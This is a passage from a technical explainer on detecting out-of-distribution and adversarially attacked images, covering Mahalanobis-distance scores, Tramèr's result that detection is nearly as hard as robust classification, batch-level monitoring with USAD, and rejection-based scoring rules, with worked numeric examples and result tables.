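5. Do the same at several layers and add up the results, $s(x)=\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$. A logistic regression sets the weights $\alpha_\ell$ from a small sample of images to accept and images to refuse.

The score keeps information that softmax discards. If each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities depend only on the differences between the squared distances to the class means, so an image far from every class can still get a confident label.

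Suppose a layer has two features, with variances of 4 and 0.25. Cats average (2, 1) and ships average (8, 1). The squared distance from an input to a class average is the squared difference in the first feature divided by 4, plus the squared difference in the second divided by 0.25.

| Image | Features | Squared distance to cats | Squared distance to ships | Score | Softmax label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
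| Clean cat | (4, 1) | 1 | 4 | −1 | cat, 82% |
| Teapot | (2, 3) | 16 | 25 | −16 | cat, 99% |
| Attacked cat | (6, 2) | 8 | 5 | −5 | ship, 82% |
| Cat attacked with the detector in mind | (6, 1) | 4 | 1 | −1 | ship, 82% |

The clean cat and the teapot both lie two units from the average cat, and softmax assigns higher confidence to the teapot. A threshold of −4 accepts the clean cat and refuses the teapot and the first attacked cat. It also accepts the last image as a ship, because this attacker changed only the first feature, which varies a lot even without an attack.

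### One score, two tunings

Lee and colleagues got an FPR95 of 3.6% with CIFAR-10 as the known dataset and house numbers as the unknown one. Softmax confidence got 67.5% and ODIN got 13.5%. Using distance at the last layer alone gave 45.5%, and adding either the small alteration or the other layers cut this to between 7% and 9%.

These figures depend on generous tuning. For each OOD dataset, the team chose the layer weights and other settings using 1,000 known images and 1,000 images from the OOD dataset being tested. They tuned the detector again for attacked images. They also tried tuning it only on images from a one-step attack, which comes closest to using a single detector for both OOD and attacked images. The table gives AUROC in per cent for five of their six networks, averaged over three OOD datasets and four attacks.

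| Network and known dataset | OOD images, tuned on OOD images | OOD images, tuned on the one-step attack | Attacked images, tuned on the one-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 98.5 | 92.7 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.4 | 98.0 | 92.7 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 98.3 | 84.9 | 92.3 |
| DenseNet, house numbers | 99.6 | 99.5 | 97.3 |
| ResNet, house numbers | 99.7 | 98.9 | 88.5 |

A shared tuning barely reduces performance on four of these networks but lowers it by more than 13 points on the other, where FPR95 for house numbers rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. Lee and colleagues write that their detector, tuned on attacks, outperforms ODIN even when ODIN has OOD images to tune on, but their results include exceptions. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet and house numbers, the attack-tuned detector had an FPR95 of 24.2%, worse than ODIN's 13.5%.

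The survey's entry for this method combines the first row's 98.7% and 92.7%, although they come from different tunings. The mismatch hardly matters for that network, but for the CIFAR-100 ResNet it would hide most of the performance lost to sharing.

Detection also varied a great deal across the four attacks. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the detector tuned on the one-step attack had an AUROC of 99.9% against that attack but 78.1% against DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that changes the predicted label. All four attacks were designed to fool only the classifier, not the detector.

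### Other shared scores

Karunanayake and colleagues describe several other post-hoc scores that flag both kinds of input. The results below have CIFAR-10 as the known dataset.

| Method | What a suspicious image shows | OOD images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient features | unusual gradients at several layers, as judged by a small second network | AUROC 98.8% | AUROC 95.6% |
| iDECODe (conformal equivariance) | features that change in an unexpected way when a program transforms the image | AUROC 89.5% | AUROC 95.6% |
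| RED (Gaussian-process residuals) | an uncertain estimate of how far the classifier's confidence is off | AUPR 86.3% | AUPR about 75% |
| Flow reconstruction error | a poor reconstruction by a model of the training images, or an untypical position in that model | AUROC 96.0% | AUROC 99.9% (PGD), 95.1% (Carlini–Wagner) |

iDECODe starts from a network that has learned how its features should change when, for example, the image turns by 90 degrees. It adds up the errors over several transformations and compares the total with those of known images. The comparison bounds the share of clean images that it wrongly flags, a guarantee that the others in the table lack.

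RED gives each training image a target score based on whether the classifier labelled it correctly. It then trains a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of error with each estimate, to predict the gap between this target and the classifier's softmax confidence. A wide margin of error means the image is unlike the training data.

The flow-based method addresses the weakness of plain likelihood that appeared with generated cars on white backgrounds. A normalising flow is a reversible network that turns images into points that follow a bell curve in many dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions and a spread of 1 in each, nearly all the points lie about 55 units from the centre, although the density is highest at the centre. The method therefore penalises points that are too near the centre as well as those too far from it.

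The survey gives the same figure, 95.63%, for gradient features and iDECODe on attacked images, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. These results are mostly for standard attacks on the classifier, and high scores against such attacks are weak evidence of how well a detector would handle an attacker who also tries to evade it.

### The cost of a refusal

Suppose an attacker alters 100 photographs of cats. A system with a detector refuses 95 and mislabels five, while an adversarially trained classifier without a detector labels 50 correctly and 50 wrongly. The system with the detector scores 95% against the classifier's 50% if refusals count as successes, but 0% against 50% if only correct labels count. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and $c$ for a refusal, the total penalties are $5+95c$ and 50, so the detector is better only if $c$ is below about 0.47.

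If a model refuses a hospital scan, a radiologist may simply read it instead. This adds little work if the model refuses one scan a day, but a lot if it refuses every scan. An attacker who cannot cause a wrong label can still make the model refuse a valid input. The more reliably a detector flags attacked images, the more reliably an ordinary attack meant to change the label will get valid images refused.

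### Sixteen detectors under ordinary attacks

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested whether 16 existing detectors flag attacked images. They extended the OpenOOD benchmark with attacks on an ordinarily trained classifier. The test is mild because the attacks were not designed to fool the detectors too. PGD had a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet, while DeepFool searched for the smallest change needed to alter the classifier's prediction.

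The table gives AUROC in per cent for telling clean from attacked images, for five of the detectors.

| Detector | PGD, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-100 | PGD, ImageNet | DeepFool, CIFAR-10 | DeepFool, CIFAR-100 | DeepFool, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 43.6 | 27.0 | 4.1 | 86.9 | 65.9 | 60.8 |
| Energy | 39.6 | 24.5 | 0.1 | 84.7 | 65.4 | 63.8 |
| KNN | 69.2 | 43.1 | 55.7 | 85.8 | 63.1 | 58.1 |
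| Mahalanobis distance | 84.5 | 84.2 | 99.95 | 79.6 | 52.5 | 49.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 82.7 | 77.1 | 95.2 | 85.8 | 81.0 | 65.1 |

Lorenz and colleagues judge all 16 detectors they test inadequate, and say only the two that use Mahalanobis distance partly succeed. Mahalanobis distance separates images attacked with PGD from clean ImageNet photographs almost perfectly, but it does no better than chance on images attacked with DeepFool.

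The energy score's 0.1% is odd because it means a PGD image nearly always scores as more familiar than a clean one. PGD keeps raising the wrong class's logit long after the label has changed, which lowers the energy. A detector that also refused images with unusually low energy would catch these images, but an attacker could avoid it by stopping earlier, as DeepFool does.

Lorenz and colleagues also compared heat maps of the image regions the classifier relied on. Attacks generally shifted these regions, but DeepFool often shifted them very little, so heat maps would probably miss many of the same attacked images as the scores do.

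Under the strict form of unified robustness, accepting an attacked image of a cat is a failure only if the classifier then mislabels it. These classifiers had no defence, and PGD changed the label of more than 99% of the images, so acceptance here nearly always meant a wrong label.

### Why detecting attacks is nearly as hard as classifying them

Poor results from existing detectors leave open whether a better one is within reach. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Florian Tramèr proves that any detector robust at a budget ε yields a classifier equally robust at ε/2. A "detector" here may refuse altered images but has to label clean ones correctly. The new classifier works as follows:

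1. Run the detector. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search the images within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector does not refuse, and use the label of that image.

In a simple example, an image has one pixel of value 100, and ε is 8. The detector labels values from 98 to 102 "cat" and refuses all others between 92 and 108. An attacker who can change the pixel by at most 4 moves it to 104, and the detector refuses. The search then covers 100 to 108 and finds "cat". It can't find a wrong label, because the attacker and the search can each move the pixel by at most 4, and the detector makes no mistakes within 8 of the original value. The search always finds a label because the original image is within its range.

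The argument needs a true distance, in which two steps never take you further than the sum of their lengths. It therefore covers the usual norms but not stickers on an object, whose size researchers usually measure by area. It also assumes robustness to every allowed change, not just to known attacks. The proof defines a classifier that can't be run in practice, because for a real network the search in step 2 would have to cover too many nearby images, and the detector's output has no simple structure that would shorten it.

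Tramèr argues that even an unusable classifier of this kind would be surprising, because the conversion needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but accuracy on new images is far lower. This argument is a judgement about current methods, not a theorem, and he acknowledges that nobody knows whether extra computation at test time could make up for missing data.

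He used the result to check 14 published detectors. From each paper he took the classifier's error on clean images, the share of clean images wrongly flagged and the share of attacks missed, and subtracted all three from 100%. For the Mahalanobis method of Lee and colleagues, this implies a success rate of at least 81% on CIFAR-10 at 20/255. The best classifier he could find without external training data reached 59% at half that budget. The RobustBench leader of April 2026 had 73.71% at 8/255, an easier test than 10/255. It therefore seems far more likely that stronger attacks would break the Mahalanobis method than that it was an unnoticed breakthrough in classification.

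Twelve of the 14 detectors implied results better than those of the best known classifiers, but most were tested only against fixed attacks. Raghuram and colleagues did test against an attacker who knew the detector. Their figures imply 56% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 4, whereas the best classifier reached 10% at the smaller budget of 2. On handwritten digits, their attack budget exceeded the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of another class, so an attacker could have replaced one digit with another.

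Results from methods with mathematical guarantees closely match the theory. One certified classifier for CIFAR-10 guarantees correct labels on 39% of images for perturbations up to 4/255. A certified detector guarantees a correct label or a refusal on 37% of images for perturbations up to 8/255. When both perturbation budgets double, the figures are 33% and 32%. These pairs are the best evidence that letting a model refuse inputs about doubles the budget it can withstand on a similar share of images.

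The theorem covers only attacks on known classes. Its classifier never refuses an input, so it would assign one of those classes even to an image of something else, such as a teapot. Finding out whether the original detector rejects clean OOD images requires a separate test.

### Testing a batch of images

Tramèr's proof concerns detectors that test one image at a time. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a batch of recent images differs as a whole from a reference set of clean ones. Earlier batch methods mostly compare the average features of the two sets, which requires a fairly large batch. USAD uses two other signs of an attack.

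The first is the spread of the features. For a set $Z$ and a similarity $k$ that is 1 for identical features and near 0 for very different ones, the spread is

$$V(Z)=1-\text{average of }k\big(f(z_i),f(z_j)\big)\text{ over all pairs in }Z$$

and the test uses $(V(X)-V(Y))^2$ for the reference set $X$ and the batch $Y$. If clean images have an average similarity of 0.4 and the batch has 0.1, the spreads are 0.6 and 0.9, and the statistic is 0.09.

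The second sign is instability in an image's features. USAD adds random noise to each image several times, records how the features vary, and compares these patterns between the two sets. It then combines the two statistics, giving less weight to whatever they share.

To set the threshold, USAD pools both sets and reshuffles the images many times, recomputing the combined statistic each time. It raises an alarm if the original value exceeds 95% of the reshuffled ones, which limits false alarms on clean batches to 5%.

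On CIFAR-10 with PGD at 4/255, USAD detected essentially every batch of ten attacked images, while the best competing method detected 75%. Zhou and colleagues then tried an attack that raises the classifier's loss and lowers the USAD statistic at the same time. Detection fell to 81.8% for batches of ten but was 99.8% for batches of 20. Combining spread and instability matters here, because when each statistic was used alone and attacked directly, spread detected 18.6% of batches of ten and instability detected 38.8%.

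A patient attacker can evade detection more easily by placing only a few attacked images in each batch. In batches of 50, USAD raised an alarm 90% of the time when 20 images were attacked, but only 35% of the time when ten were. Spread alone raised an alarm 77.8% of the time with ten attacked images, so combining the statistics can reduce detection. A single attacked image among 49 clean ones would very probably pass.

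An alarm also doesn't show which images caused it or whether an attacker was involved. Zhou and colleagues point out that harmless changes in the incoming images can trigger it too, and a run of teapot images might well do so. They present the test as a monitor that can switch on other defences or call in a human. It is useful in front of a classifier, but it can't be used to decide whether to accept an individual image.

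### Refusing only some attacked images

Refusals do less harm if a system refuses only the attacked images that it would have mislabelled. Coupled rejection metrics, proposed in 2021, pursue this with two scores. One is softmax confidence, the probability the model gives its top class. The other estimates $p_y$, the probability it gives the true class. When the label is right, the two probabilities are equal. When it is wrong and the top class has more than one half, the true class must have less than one half. So if the estimate were exact, a system that accepted only images scoring above one half on both would accept no wrong labels.

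The system has no access to the true class, so it multiplies its confidence by a learned correction factor between 0 and 1. Suppose an attacked image of a cat gets 70% for "dog" and 25% for "cat". The ideal factor is about 0.36, which lowers the confidence to 25%, the probability of the true class, and the system refuses. If the attack leaves "cat" on top with 60%, the ideal factor is 1 and the system accepts the image with its correct label. The guarantee holds only if the learned factor is accurate enough, and an attacker can try to distort the factor as well as change the label.

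Stratified rejection, a proposal from 2023, changes the scoring instead. Refusing an image that an attacker has barely touched should cost more than refusing one with a large change. For an image $x$ of class $y$, the loss is the worst case over all allowed changes:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the system accepts } x+\delta \text{ with a wrong label}\\ r(\|\delta\|) & \text{if it refuses } x+\delta\\ 0 & \text{if it labels } x+\delta \text{ correctly}\end{cases}$$

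where the refusal cost $r$ never rises as the change grows. For example, $r$ might fall evenly from 1 for an unaltered image to 0 at a change of 8. A system that starts refusing at a change of 2 then has a loss of 0.75, and one that starts at 6 has a loss of 0.25. Setting $r$ to 1 everywhere gives the strict rule, on which a refusal is as bad as a wrong label. Setting it to 1 for clean images and 0 for altered ones gives Tramèr's rule. The choice of $r$ thus makes explicit an assumption that most detection results leave unstated.

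A construction from Tramèr's paper turns a robust classifier into a detector that refuses an image whenever some other image within a set radius gets a different label. Suppose the classifier labels a cat correctly under every change up to 8, and the radius is 4. By the same reasoning about distances, the detector gives the right label for every change up to 4 and accepts no wrong label for any change up to 12. With a radius of 2, the limits are 6 and 10. Increasing the radius therefore extends the protection against wrong labels, but reduces the range of guaranteed correct labels by the same amount. The check also doesn't reliably reject out-of-distribution images such as teapots, since a network can label a teapot and all its neighbours "ship".

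### A detector in front of a robust classifier

Karunanayake and colleagues propose a unified defence that puts an OOD detector in front of an adversarially trained classifier. The detector can reject wrong labels but cannot add any, so with the RobustBench leader as the classifier, at most about 26% of attacked CIFAR-10 images could be accepted with a wrong label under known attacks at 8/255.

Correct labels have no such protection, because an attacker who wants a refusal needs to defeat only the detector. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked a detector that uses Mahalanobis distance with a Vision Transformer in this way, and its AUROC fell far below chance. With that detector in front, even a perfectly robust classifier would receive few of the attacked cats. The detector must itself be robust, and making it so costs the pair much of the simplicity that the survey's argument for unified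 methods relies on.

None of the 16 methods in the survey's summary puts a separate OOD detector before an adversarially trained classifier. ATD comes closest, but it was tested with separate attacks on the classifier and the discriminator, so the results do not show how many attacked images would pass the discriminator and be classified correctly.
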